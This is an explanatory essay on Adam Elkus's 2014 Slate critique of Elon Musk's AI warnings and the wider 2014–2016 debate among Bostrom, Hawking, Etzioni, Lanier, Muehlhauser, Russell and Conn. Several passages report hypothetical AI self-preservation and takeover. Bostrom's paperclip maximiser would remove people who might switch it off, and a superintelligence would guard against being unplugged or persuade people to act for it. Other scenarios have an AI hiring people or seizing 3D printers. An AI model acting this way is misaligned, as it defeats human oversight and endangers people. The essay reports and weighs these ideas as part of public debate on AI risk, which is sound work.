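# Adam Elkus's 2014 Slate critique of public warnings about AI

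## What had Musk and Hawking said about AI, and who was Adam Elkus?

Adam Elkus, a security analyst and doctoral student, published "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence" in the online magazine Slate on 30 October 2014. He was responding to Elon Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Six days earlier, Musk had told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that artificial intelligence (AI) was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", and had compared work on it to summoning a demon. Elkus considered such talk a technopanic, meaning public alarm about a new technology that exceeds the evidence of harm, and thought it would make ordinary people more helpless in dealing with their machines.

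Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were among several prominent people who warned about AI in 2014, and news reports soon grouped the two together. An archived front page of Slate's *Future Tense* (2014), the section that carried Elkus's essay, lists it at 6:47 p.m. on 30 October, with a subtitle that mentions only Musk. Hawking had signed an op-ed on AI that spring, but he made his starkest statement on the subject almost five weeks after Elkus wrote.

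### The warnings in order of date

Hawking wrote the op-ed with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a well-known AI textbook, and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Elkus would criticise Russell in Slate two years later. The op-ed came out in The Huffington Post in April, according to Live Science's *Stephen Hawking*, a news report from that December, and Wei quoted it on a personal blog on 22 April, in *We should take Skynet seriously*. The Independent published its version, also cited here as *Stephen Hawking*, on 1 May, with a headline asking whether "we" are "taking AI seriously enough".

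While the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) asked readers not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets. In the medium term, AI might bring great wealth and great economic dislocation. Further off, machines might outdo people at finance, research, politics and weapons design, and the question would then be whether anyone could control them at all. They also thought AI might help to end war, disease and poverty. They complained that hardly anyone outside four small non-profit institutes was studying the risks. Three of the four signatories, Hawking, Tegmark and Russell, sat on the advisory board of one of those institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (University of Cambridge, 2014). These ties don't weaken their reasoning,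 but they explain why the piece reads as a plea for research.

Musk's first remarks of the year were milder. In June he told CNBC that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the field, and he mentioned *The Terminator*. He had joined Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher in a $40 million investment in Vicarious, a company that hoped to build an artificial brain. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* also includes a reply from the investor Roger McNamee, who told CNBC that worrying about AI was "irrelevant" in a world of mass surveillance and unwinnable wars.

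Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, then published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in Britain in July and in the United States in September, according to *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014). Musk recommended the book on Twitter in early August and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet that day, reproduced in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014), Musk hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but thought it "increasingly probable" that they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system.

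By 16 September, Slate had run an excerpt from Bostrom's book under the headline "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines". A MetaFilter thread, *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), linked to it that day. Slate had therefore given its readers Bostrom's careful case for alarm some six weeks before it published Elkus's reply to Musk.

That reply came at the centenary symposium of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department on 24 October, when someone in the audience asked Musk whether he had plans to enter AI and whether the technology was nearly ready. In his answer, which takes up about a hundred words in the transcript accompanying The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, Musk said that people should be very careful with AI. If he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, it was "probably that".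 He was "increasingly inclined" to want regulatory oversight, "maybe" both nationally and internationally, so that nobody did anything very foolish. Then he said that with AI "we're summoning the demon", and recalled the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but can't. Asked a follow-up question about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, he replied that HAL was "like a puppy dog" by comparison. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he was so deep in thought about the subject that he missed the next question and had to ask for it again.

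Most of Musk's hedges had disappeared from coverage within days. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote on 27 October that Musk had called for an international regulatory framework, which is much firmer than Musk's "increasingly inclined" and "maybe". The headline kept the demon image. Elkus also focused his criticism on the imagery, and in the passage reposted in Subrealism's *don't fear artificial intelligence?* (2014), he remarks on how close to Halloween Musk had spoken.

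Hawking's interview with the BBC dates from 2 December. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that, when asked about a new version of the system he used to communicate, he said simple forms of AI had already proved very useful, but full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said such a machine would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, and humans could not compete because their biological evolution is slow. Elkus wrote in October, so he cannot have been answering this interview. If he had Hawking in mind at all, the relevant text is the spring op-ed, which people still remembered. The Daily Dot opened its piece on Musk's demon remark by recalling it.

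### The argument behind the warnings

Musk offered an image at MIT but no reasoning. The reasoning was in Bostrom's book and, in much shorter form, in the op-ed. It uses the terms "superintelligence," meaning a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, and "existential risk," meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

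Hawking and colleagues wrote that no physical law prevents particles from forming something that computes better than a human brain. If engineers built a machine somewhat better than they are at designing machines, it could improve its own design, and each improved version could do the same. The mathematician Irving Good described this possibility in 1965, and the writer Vernor Vinge called the result the "singularity". If each round of improvement is faster than the last, the machine may surpass people before they have decided what to do about it.

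A fast and clever machine isn't necessarily dangerous, so the argument also needs a claim about goals. Bostrom made that claim in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), an interview with the book's publisher, Oxford University Press. He described a superintelligence whose only goal is to have as many paperclips in the world as possible. Even without any hostility toward people, it would have a reason to get rid of them, because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because the atoms in their bodies could be made into more paperclips. Bostrom thought that most final goals would lead to the same result, since almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that stays switched on and controls a lot of material. The builders would have to find one of the rare goals that are good for humanity, and then work out how to give the machine only that goal. Nobody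 knew how to do this in 2014, though Bostrom thought researchers had made a little progress by ruling out several tempting methods.

Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would expect people to try to pull the plug and would take precautions. He asked whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against humans if every human had an off-switch at the back of the neck. He said that even a machine without arms or weapons would not be safe, since it might persuade people to act for it.

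Critics at the time attacked both halves of the argument. On self-improvement, one MetaFilter commenter objected that a program that kept testing and adjusting itself would almost certainly get stuck at a "local optimum", a design that no small change improves, long before it became superintelligent. Another replied that improvement didn't need to be infinite, since a machine that thought as well as its designers and then became a thousand times faster would be enough to worry about. They disagreed about how quickly returns diminish, which nobody could settle with the systems of 2014.

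Martin Tornberg, a reader of Bostrom's interview, commented underneath it that no superhuman intelligence would care about paperclips, because that is not an intelligent thing to want. He and Bostrom mean different things by "intelligence". Bostrom's example treats it as skill at reaching any goal, while for Tornberg it includes good judgement about which goals are worth having. Charlie Ortiz, who ran AI research at the software company Nuance, held a view close to Tornberg's. He told Live Science that the fears were "way overblown". He thought they rested on a belief that species become more violent as they become more intelligent, and he would "like to think the opposite". His objection applies better to Musk's demon than to Bostrom's paperclip machine, which is not violent by temperament and does its damage as a side effect.

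None of these people said the danger was close. In Bostrom's own survey of AI experts, the median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by about the middle of the century, and he stressed that it could come much sooner or much later. None of them asked for a halt to building AI, either. Bostrom called the question of whether to stop "somewhat idle", because too many people in too many fields had reasons to carry on.

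### What AI could do in 2014

The AI of the day was narrow. Bostrom told Oxford University Press that the world had mostly specialised systems, which played chess, ranked search results, transcribed speech or managed stock, often better than people could. Experimental programs with general abilities also existed, he said, but they were so slow as to be useless. When Hawking and colleagues wanted recent landmarks, they named self-driving cars, the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana, and the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

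Games gave the clearest measure of AI's progress. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But the Asian board game Go, which has far more possible moves, was still too hard for computers, as Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) wrote in *Go-bot, go*, an engineering magazine article published that July. In January 2016, Google wrote in *AlphaGo* that computers still generally played Go at an amateur level. But the same post mentions that in 2014 Google's algorithms had learned dozens of Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen, so one method worked for many tasks.

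Hawking's communication software was a typical example of everyday AI. The British firm SwiftKey had helped to build it, and it learned how he thought and suggested his next word. Ortiz said that computers needed "lots of work" before they came close to superintelligence. Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that both the computing power and the algorithms for full AI were a long way off. He still expected full AI within a few decades, and granted that it might help people, ignore them or conceivably destroy them. The sceptics and the worriers largely agreed about existing AI, but disagreed about how far they could extrapolate from it.

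### Adam Elkus and Future Tense

Elkus came to AI from the study of war. He earned a bachelor's degree in diplomacy and world affairs at Occidental College and a master's in security studies at Georgetown University, according to his biography at New America, a Washington think tank. An undated OODA Loop profile describes him as a doctoral student in international relations at American University and an editor of Red Team Journal. According to the other biographies, he was a doctoral student at George Mason University in computational social science, which uses computer models to study societies. Before the Slate critique, he had written mostly about conflict. His articles listed by Small Wars Journal range from pieces on Mexican drug violence and covert operations in 2011 to one on social science and the US Army's counterinsurgency manual in May 2014.

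New America described his research interest as the "computational modeling of adversarial decision behavior with multi-agent system models". In this work, which borrows from AI, the researcher writes many small programs, gives each one rules for making decisions, and lets them compete to see what strategies emerge. In an interview, *#Monday Musings* (2015), Elkus chose *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots* over the military classics as the book that best explains strategy, because it examines how even simple animals choose what to do in a hostile environment. His background gave him some sense of what artificial agents are and how limited they are. But he was not an AI researcher in the sense that Russell was, and none of the biographies mentions work on machine learning or AI safety.

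He was also a columnist for War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, and a technology research analyst at Crucial Point. His cybersecurity fellowship at New America, which may be the credential readers most often find beside his name, ran from 2015 to 2016, after he wrote the essay on Musk.

That essay appeared in Future Tense, a section of Slate and a programme of public events that the magazine ran with New America and Arizona State University. Future Tense began in 2010 through Joel Garreau, a former Washington Post writer who had joined the university. Slate joined later, and Garreau described it to The State Press (2014), the university's student newspaper, as a "media megaphone partner". The early events took place in Washington, and Garreau told ASU News' *Future Tense* that they were about how to govern technologies "that barely exist yet".

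Slate's *What Is Future Tense?* (2012) introduced the section as "the citizen's guide to the future" and said it would look past the latest gadgets to how robotics, synthetic biology and other technologies would change people's lives. One of the section's recurring questions was whether a society can govern technology democratically. It was intended for citizens and policymakers, not engineers. On the front page in early November 2014, Elkus's essay appeared between an item on a life-saving drone and one on a woman's complaint about Google Street View.

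## What did Elkus argue in 2014, and does the argument work?

In Slate's listing, the subtitle of "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence" quotes Musk's phrase "our biggest existential threat" and adds, "He's wrong." In the closing part of the essay, Elkus argues that Musk's way of talking about AI will do harm, not that AI is no such threat. This account of his reasoning relies on that closing part, which the blog Subrealism reposted on 16 November 2014. It is four paragraphs long and begins just as Elkus leaves the subject of regulation. The biggest harm from "AI fear mongering", he writes, "may not lie in the regulatory realm". He expects it to fall on ordinary people who use computers.

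### From bewilderment to a loss of autonomy

Elkus starts with the claim that many users find computing a chore at best, and at worst so bewildering that they have to call in a specialist. He calls their condition "learned helplessness", a psychologists' term for no longer trying to control a situation after repeated failure. He adds that experts often complain about the results, because a public that doesn't know the technical details makes poor choices about technology, and so do its representatives.

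Elkus admitted that technopanics did not create the gap between the "Linuxless masses and the Geek Squad", but said they "arguably worsen it". (Linux is an operating system popular with programmers, and the Geek Squad is an American computer-repair service.) When someone as famous as Musk describes AI in mystical language, Elkus argued, people learn to "fear and despise what they don't understand" instead of getting used to the "white-collar robot" that may soon join their workplace. He even hoped they might empathise with the robot. He feared that mystical talk about AI would widen the gap between the technologists who make self-driving cars and everyone else who will ride in them.

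Finally, Elkus argued that fear reduces people's autonomy. He noted that policy debates often depend on what it means for a machine to be autonomous, but he thought human autonomy was easier to define. People have it when they understand everyday technology "at least on some level" and can make confident decisions about using it. If Elkus was right, Musk's warning would weaken the control over machines that Musk was afraid of losing. Elkus wanted users to "take charge of technology".

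Elkus conceded that experts who expect AI to reshape everything from romance to national security "could be wrong", because AI has often failed to live up to expectations. He also agreed with Musk that society can't leave AI purely to the programmers. Musk had told his MIT audience that he was inclined to favour regulatory oversight, so the two men were closer on who should have a say in AI than the subtitle suggests.

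### Sagan's demons and Musk's

Elkus accuses Musk of abandoning the science behind Tesla's cars for the superstition of what Carl Sagan called the "demon-haunted world". Sagan, an astronomer, used the phrase as the title of a 1995 book defending scientific thinking against superstition and pseudoscience. The phrase suits Musk's wording, since he had said "demon", but he was using a figure of speech, while Sagan was criticising people who believed in such things. Musk's point can easily be made without the supernatural: people who build a very capable AI will be sure they can control it, and they will be mistaken. That may be false, but it is a claim about overconfident engineers, not a superstition. Bostrom's book and the spring op-ed by Hawking and his co-authors had made the case without supernatural language.

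The comparison with horror films has a similar weakness. Elkus likens Musk to the village elder who sends a mob to kill the monster in the castle, but in those films the monster is usually real. Elkus might answer that the monster is often harmless until the mob arrives, but then he would have to show that AI is harmless too.

Near the end, Elkus writes that "worrying about science fiction like Skynet" could deepen the digital divide. Skynet is the AI that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Here he goes beyond objecting to Musk's language and treats the danger itself as fiction. His only support in the reposted passage is AI's record of disappointment, which is a reason to doubt that powerful AI will come soon but has little bearing on whether it would be safe.

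When Elkus calls Musk's warning a "technopanic", he means that the alarm is out of proportion. He is assuming that the danger is small, and he would need another argument to show it. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) uses a broader definition from a 2013 article by Thierer, in which technopanics are "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. A technopanic in that sense could be entirely justified, so the label wouldn't count against Musk's warning.

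### A prediction about the public

Elkus's main claim is a prediction that alarming talk about AI "could very well" worsen people's helplessness and "may reduce" their autonomy. He cites no survey or experiment in the reposted passage. A researcher could test the claim by comparing people who had heard warnings like Musk's with people who hadn't, to see whether the first group understood less about AI or felt less able to make decisions about it.

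There are reasons to doubt that the warnings would make people feel more helpless. Learned helplessness comes from a person's own repeated failures. Years of confusing error messages might well produce it, but it is less obvious that a remark at MIT would make it worse. Alarm can also make people curious. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier recorded a long critique of the AI debate in November 2014 because he had seen news reports of Musk's and Hawking's comments, according to the introduction to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). Lanier was already an expert, so his response is a poor guide to how the customers at the Genius Bar would react, but Elkus doesn't consider that some of them might want to know more.

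He also uses "autonomy" to mean a personal skill, such as making sensible choices about one's own phone or car. Musk and Bostrom feared losing something much larger, which was humanity's control over machines far more capable than itself. A person could be excellent with computers and have no influence on that. Better-informed voters might help keep that control by choosing better rules for AI companies, and Elkus comes near this idea when he mentions poor regulatory choices. But he doesn't develop it in the passage, and his examples are all of people using products.

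The best defence of Elkus is that his prediction could be true even if the danger is real. If Musk was right, governments would need voters who could tell a useful safety rule from a useless one, and stories about pentagrams and holy water would not teach them how. Musk wanted regulators to act, but the man in his story always fails to control the demon, which might even make people fatalistic. Lanier noticed the same tension. He thought talk of an existential threat was a "silly way of expressing anxiety" about technology because it describes an end of human agency. But he granted that it is also a call for more human agency, so "maybe it's functional".

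This defence gets some support from a writer on the other side, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. He considers the risk from AI undeniable and compares those who reject it to climate-change deniers. Yet in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he suggests that sensational media coverage has probably given many AI researchers a "Terminator-aversion", so that they associate every mention of AI risk with Hollywood. If he is right, lurid warnings do harm, but to experts, whom Elkus wasn't worried about. Yampolskiy also lists an objection very close to Elkus's, that raising concerns about advanced AI may add to public misunderstanding of science, but he leaves it for future work without replying to it.

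Even with this defence, Elkus leaves out the case that matters most to Musk, which is that AI might wipe people out. He writes, "Let's assume, however, that they are right", but "they" are the experts who expect AI to change society. If AI might also wipe people out, a frightening image that led to better oversight could be worth some public confusion, and Elkus would have to weigh the oversight against the confusion. He also gives no reason to object to a sober warning. His argument works best as advice to Musk to choose his words more carefully.

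### Etzioni on intelligence and autonomy

Elkus doesn't show that Musk misunderstood how AI works. In the reposted passage, he doesn't discuss how AI systems learn, where their goals come from or whether they could improve themselves, and he sets aside machine autonomy to discuss human autonomy. Emerj's 2015 article *This Might Be the Real Tragedy About Elon Musk's Fears* also summarises his objection as one to Musk's references to the supernatural. Readers had to go to someone like Oren Etzioni for a criticism of the technical idea behind the warnings.

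Etzioni, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had worked in the field for more than 20 years. In December 2014 he published an article that a blogger excerpted in *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014). Etzioni thought the popular dystopian picture of AI was wrong "for one simple reason: it equates intelligence with autonomy". People who hold this picture assume that a smart computer will create its own goals, have its own will and use its speed and databases to beat humans. Etzioni thought a machine could be very intelligent without any of this. The blogger's headline included the line "Watson doesn't know it won Jeopardy!", about IBM's quiz-winning computer, which fits Etzioni's view.

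The distinction is sound, but it may not make anyone safer. SeekingEternity posted a link to the article on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, and asked what others thought (*Etzioni*, 2014). One commenter, Luke_A_Somers, replied that a dangerous AI would not need to invent its own ultimate goals, because it could do enough damage pursuing the goals people gave it. Another, Kawoomba, wrote that a general problem-solving machine might try to exterminate the human race after a single careless request, such as to make the trains run on time. Kawoomba added that programmers could easily turn a machine that only answers questions into one that acts, by putting it in a loop in which it looks at the state of the world, works out the best next step, takes it and looks again.

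A commenter in the thread called chaosmage found it plausible that general intelligence and autonomy go together, but wanted a much more rigorous argument for it. Chaosmage thought the existing arguments were good enough for someone who wondered whether they were allowed to believe it, but not to compel someone like Etzioni. Kawoomba had attributed Etzioni's view to motivated reasoning, and chaosmage thought saying so would not persuade Etzioni.

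Yampolskiy later gave a similar reply to the idea that AI can remain "just a tool", like satellite navigation. He thought the boundary between a tool and a general AI was fuzzy and would shift as the tool became more capable. Etzioni's argument therefore depends on what people choose to build. He is right to separate intelligence from autonomy if they only build systems that answer questions and wait, but the distinction is little reassurance if they find it useful to build systems that pursue goals.

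Etzioni also came to share Elkus's concern for the public. In 2017, after Musk warned U.S. governors about AI, Etzioni called the existential threat "a distraction" from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. According to Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, he opposed a new regulatory body and wanted people to have better information about what AI can and cannot do.

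### Lanier on the myth of AI

Lanier was closer to Elkus from the start. He published his critique on the website Edge on 14 November, two weeks after Elkus's essay. He thought much talk about AI was religion in technical language, with the coming superintelligence as an all-powerful god that people should regard with "terrified awe" and its arrival as the end of days. In his view, the enthusiasts who welcome it and the worriers who dread it believe the same myth. Like Elkus, he thought the myth was doing the damage: "the mythology is the problem, not the algorithms".

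Lanier explained the damage in more detail than Elkus did. One of his examples was the recommendation engine, a program that suggests films, books or romantic partners. It learns from what people choose, but many of them chose something an earlier recommendation had shown them, so nobody can tell how far the program is measuring people's tastes and how far it is manipulating them. Lanier thought people accept its suggestions anyway because they believe something intelligent is making them.

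His other main example is automatic translation. Researchers spent decades looking for a compact set of translation rules and failed. In the 1990s, IBM and others had more success by matching new text with a huge stock of existing human translations. These systems need fresh examples every day because slang and current events keep changing. Companies gather the examples from millions of human translators without their knowledge or any payment. Lanier argued that a company hides these translators when it presents the result as the work of an artificial mind. He compared this to telling labourers that they are building a pyramid for a god when they are building it for an elite.

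Elkus and Lanier both thought that mystical talk about AI leaves ordinary people with less power and technologists with more. Elkus worried that people would be too frightened of machines to learn about them, while Lanier worried that people would trust them too much. Both could happen, to different people or to the same person, but better technical skills would only partly solve Lanier's problem. Users who understand recommendation engines still can't see what they would have chosen without one, and understanding translation software doesn't get a translator paid.

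Lanier did address the existential threat directly, with a thought experiment about small, cheap drones that kill people. In one version, teenagers or terrorists make the drones on 3D printers. In the other, an AI takes over the printers and does the same. Lanier said the danger comes from the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, and that it hardly matters who or what controls it. He concluded that society should work out how to stop killer drones from spreading. He considered worry about the algorithm a distraction, especially as no algorithm at the time was good enough to run such an attack.

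This is good advice about drones but a weak answer to Bostrom, because Lanier's AI is only as capable as the teenagers, and Bostrom was worried about an AI far more capable than anyone. Police can find and arrest teenagers, but Yampolskiy argues that a more intelligent adversary would do more harm and be harder for humans to defeat. He also points out that an AI with internet access could affect the world by hiring people or using digital currency, so there may be no single actuator to control.

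### The reply in "Two mistakes"

Luke Muehlhauser answered several of these criticisms in December 2014 in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum. He ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He named Musk, Hawking and Bostrom as the people who had caused the stir, and tried to correct two common misunderstandings of the case for concern about AI.

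The first is that the case depends on powerful AI arriving soon. Muehlhauser and Bostrom in fact expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted research to begin at once because they thought it would take several decades to make such systems safe. Elkus's point about AI's disappointing history doesn't weaken their argument, since a long delay would give researchers the time they needed for that work. Muehlhauser also had little faith in predictions, because AI experts had a mixed record of forecasting and no one could tell from trends in computer hardware when the necessary algorithms would be discovered. He advised readers to doubt anyone who was confident that human-level AI was near or far off.

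The second misunderstanding is that machines will "wake up" and turn on people out of malice. Muehlhauser thought this unlikely and said it made AI seem too human. He and Elkus both rejected this Skynet scenario. Muehlhauser worried instead that a capable machine would protect itself and gather resources to reach a goal that didn't quite match human values, and would harm people as a side effect, as in Bostrom's paperclip example. Such a machine would not need a will of its own in Etzioni's sense. But Muehlhauser assumed that human-level AI, "unlike today's simple AI systems", would make plans and carry them out by itself, and he didn't argue that people would have to build it that way.

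He also reported a survey in which the most-cited living AI scientists assigned probabilities to five possible outcomes of human-level AI. On average, they gave "on balance good" 40%, the highest of the five, and "existential catastrophe" 8%. These estimates don't support Musk's comparison of AI to a demon that always wins. But they don't show that he was wrong to call AI the "biggest existential threat", because 8% could still be higher than the probability of existential catastrophe from any other threat.

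Muehlhauser admitted that his points did not prove that AI was a serious existential threat. The technical problems might look easier after a few more decades of research, or countries might cooperate as they did in agreeing to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. He could not tell whether AI risk research was like ozone research in 1980, with a manageable problem ahead, or like climate science in 1975, when a few scientists had made an early case but there was no consensus.

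## How did readers respond, and what did Elkus argue next?

Elkus's essay on Musk seems to have drawn few public replies. The Subrealism repost has no comments. Nearly a year after Musk spoke at MIT, a writer at Emerj mentioned Elkus among the people who disagreed with Musk, and thought many of the objections "quite valid". The writer was more troubled by how people were arguing. Ben Goertzel, a prominent advocate of building general AI, had half-jokingly likened Musk to the Taliban in an article he later replaced with a milder one. A futurist channel on Google+ had declared that a blog post "COMPLETELY" dismantled the fear of AI. The writer feared that two camps would defend their positions and forget to find out whether AI was dangerous. Elkus had contributed a little to this kind of arguing himself when he cast Musk as the village elder leading a mob.

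In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its Luddite Award to AI "alarmists". Rob Atkinson, who ran ITIF, told CNET that Musk was "the antithesis of a Luddite" but was giving Luddites "aid and comfort". Atkinson thought it was fair to ask for safe and responsible AI, and objected only to the recipients' tone, which he said "scares people". His objection is close to Elkus's complaint about technopanic.

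In January 2015 Musk followed his warning with a $10 million donation for AI safety research to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. That month Stuart Russell, who had co-written the 2014 op-ed with Hawking, drafted an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, and about 300 research groups had applied for Musk's money by the end of March, according to *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Quanta Magazine's interview with Russell. When Elkus wrote about AI risk in Slate again, he challenged this research rather than the public warnings.

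### Russell's proposal

The new essay, *How to Be Good* (Elkus, 2016), appeared in Future Tense on 20 April 2016. Slate also titled it, more bluntly, *Why You Can't Teach Human Values to Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Elkus mentions Musk only in passing. In 2014 he had agreed with Musk in one sentence that programmers alone shouldn't decide about AI, and now he built a whole essay on that idea. He thought Russell was treating a political question as an engineering one.

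Russell was working on value alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on the values people want it to have. He wanted AI to be "provably aligned with human values", and told Quanta Magazine that the phrase was deliberately provocative, because human values may always remain somewhat mysterious. He hoped to prove the more modest claim that a machine that had "got the basics right" could not be very harmful.

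Russell thought a machine might learn the basics through inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer gives the machine a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, and the machine looks for the behaviour that earns the highest total score. DeepMind's Atari program worked this way, using the points on the screen as its reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. Russell gave the example of a household robot that sees its owner get out of bed, grind some brown things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then seem happy. The robot should infer that people value coffee in the morning.

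In an essay for Edge, Russell added that the robot would learn to help someone who wants coffee, rather than come to want coffee itself. A robot with an English owner would learn about tea. He admitted that people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", which makes their behaviour a poor guide to their values. A robot that watched a smoker trying to quit could easily conclude that the smoker valued cigarettes above health.

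Russell proposed two partial remedies. The first was more evidence, since books, films and the web record both what people do and what others think of it, or, as he told Quanta Magazine, "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". The second, which he described in the Edge essay, was caution. The machine would start by treating a very wide range of human values as possible, and its designers would make it averse to risk, so it would have a reason to question people at length and study their literature and history before doing anything serious.

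### Elkus's case from sociology

Elkus thought social scientists had faced this before. In the 1980s the leading AI programs were expert systems, built by writing down a specialist's knowledge as facts and rules. In 1985 the sociologist Steve Woolgar called for a "sociology of machines". He reasoned that if AI succeeded, it would vindicate philosophers who think human behaviour follows rules a programmer could write out.

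Harry Collins, another sociologist, explained in a 1990 book that this was unlikely because every community has tacit knowledge that is hard or impossible to program. He called activities such as voting, praying, shopping and writing a love letter "polymorphic" because how people perform them depends on what their society expects. In Elkus's example, a Japanese care robot can behave acceptably towards elderly Japanese people only because its programmers understand Japanese society. Elkus concluded that talk of machines having human values is "frustratingly circular", since the values come from the people who built the machine.

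But the circle isn't a problem for Russell, who wants the machine to get its values from people. His method also avoids the laborious work of writing down tacit rules, which expert systems required. Collins's point about polymorphic actions is a stronger objection. If the same act can mean different things in different settings, a machine that sees only the act may infer the wrong value from it. For example, a dinner guest may finish a plate out of hunger or politeness. Elkus doesn't raise this objection to inverse reinforcement learning, which he never names.

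Elkus then says that when Russell talks about "tradeoffs" and "value functions", he is assuming that the machine should be "an artificial utilitarian". This conflates value functions with utilitarianism. A value function ranks outcomes, and it can rank them by almost anything, including whether someone kept a promise. Utilitarianism is the moral view that the best act is the one that produces the most total welfare. A robot with one owner can have a value function without being a utilitarian. Elkus's worry is more serious when a machine serves many people, because its designers then have to decide how to weigh one person's wishes against another's, and adding them up is only one option.

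### *The Birth of a Nation*

In his best-known example, Elkus takes up Russell's suggestion that machines could learn from films and asks whether a machine could learn about American race relations by watching *The Birth of a Nation*, the silent film that glorifies the Ku Klux Klan. A machine that looked for who gets rewarded and who gets punished would learn from the film that racial terror is admirable.

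Ariel Conn replied for the Future of Life Institute six days after the essay appeared, in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad* (Conn, 2016). Conn argued that Elkus wrongly implied the machine would learn from a single film, when it could watch every film, read all the reviews, and follow how public reactions changed over the years. This answers the example well, and it fits what Russell had said about learning from people's attitudes as well as their actions. A century of criticism would show the machine that most critics now find the film's politics repugnant.

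It would also find records showing that many people once admired the film. To favour the later critics, it would need a reason to give their judgement more weight. If it counts the people on each side, it may learn the prejudices of whichever period left the most records. If its designers tell it to trust recent opinion, they have made a moral choice, though probably a good one. Conn reports that Russell wanted the learning to draw on the whole human race "both now and throughout history", which makes the choice harder to avoid, since many past societies approved of slavery.

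Elkus explained the difficulty better in a much longer essay on AI and values, which Sonya Mann quoted in the newsletter Exolymph. He wrote that researchers were coming to think a system could learn values from "relatively unstructured interactions with the environment". This opened "the other can of worms" of how to bias the system towards the correct messages and away from the incorrect ones, a problem that adding more films doesn't solve.

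### Conn's other objections

The Future of Life Institute was an interested party, because it was distributing Musk's money for the kind of research Elkus criticised. Conn nevertheless called Elkus's premise "reasonable", agreeing that values are hard to teach because they differ between societies. Conn also granted that Elkus had described "an important problem" that researchers must solve to make AI safe. Most of the rebuttal concerns Elkus's treatment of Russell.

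Conn accused Elkus of taking snippets of one interview out of context, and the interview supports the accusation. When Quanta Magazine asked about differences in human values, Russell began, "That's an intrinsic problem." He said that "you could say" machines should do nothing where values conflict, then added, "That might be difficult." Elkus left out the first and last of these remarks and introduced the rest with "Not to fear, Russell counters", which made a tentative suggestion look like a confident solution.

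Conn is also right that Russell had discussed disagreement over values elsewhere. In a January 2016 talk at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, Russell listed "values differ across individuals and cultures" among the "obvious difficulties". In the Edge essay he joked about "regional variations". But Conn goes too far in saying that Elkus "essentially fabricates" Russell's position. Elkus quoted a long passage in which Russell mentions things "that we disagree on among ourselves", and told readers that Russell had acknowledged the challenge.

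Russell had noticed the problem, but he didn't necessarily have an answer to it. Conn writes that societies, officials, policymakers and the robot's owner will have to decide on its values. These people will often disagree, and Conn doesn't say who should prevail. In the interview, Russell expected a "values industry" to develop, with a strong economic incentive to get things right, because people would stop buying household robots if one cooked the cat when the fridge was empty. That incentive should work well where nearly all customers agree, as they do about cooking cats. It works less well where they disagree, and people who can't afford a robot have no influence through it. Elkus overlooked this passage, though he could have made much use of it.

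Elkus's advice that Russell should "brush up on his A.I. history" was easy for Conn to criticize, since Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Conn says that Russell's research already incorporates the lessons of past failures, but doesn't explain how. Conn also never mentions Collins, and Russell's credentials don't answer the sociological argument.

Elkus also asked why "Western, well-off, white male cisgender scientists such as Russell" should be the ones to decide which values a machine develops. That is a fair question about any small group, but by making it about one man's identity, Elkus invited Conn's misreading that Russell had no right to work on the problem. He also ignored Russell's own view that machines should hold "an extended conversation with the human race". Two days after Elkus's essay, Slate ran an interview with Russell that Conn thought explained the research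 reasonably well. This was apparently *Digital Genies* (Brogan, 2016), in which Russell says that teaching machines human values involves a good deal of uncertainty.

Conn ended by predicting that articles like Elkus's would increase public fear of AI and make research harder to fund. Elkus had accused Musk of frightening the public eighteen months earlier, and Conn gave no more evidence for the prediction than Elkus had given for his accusation.

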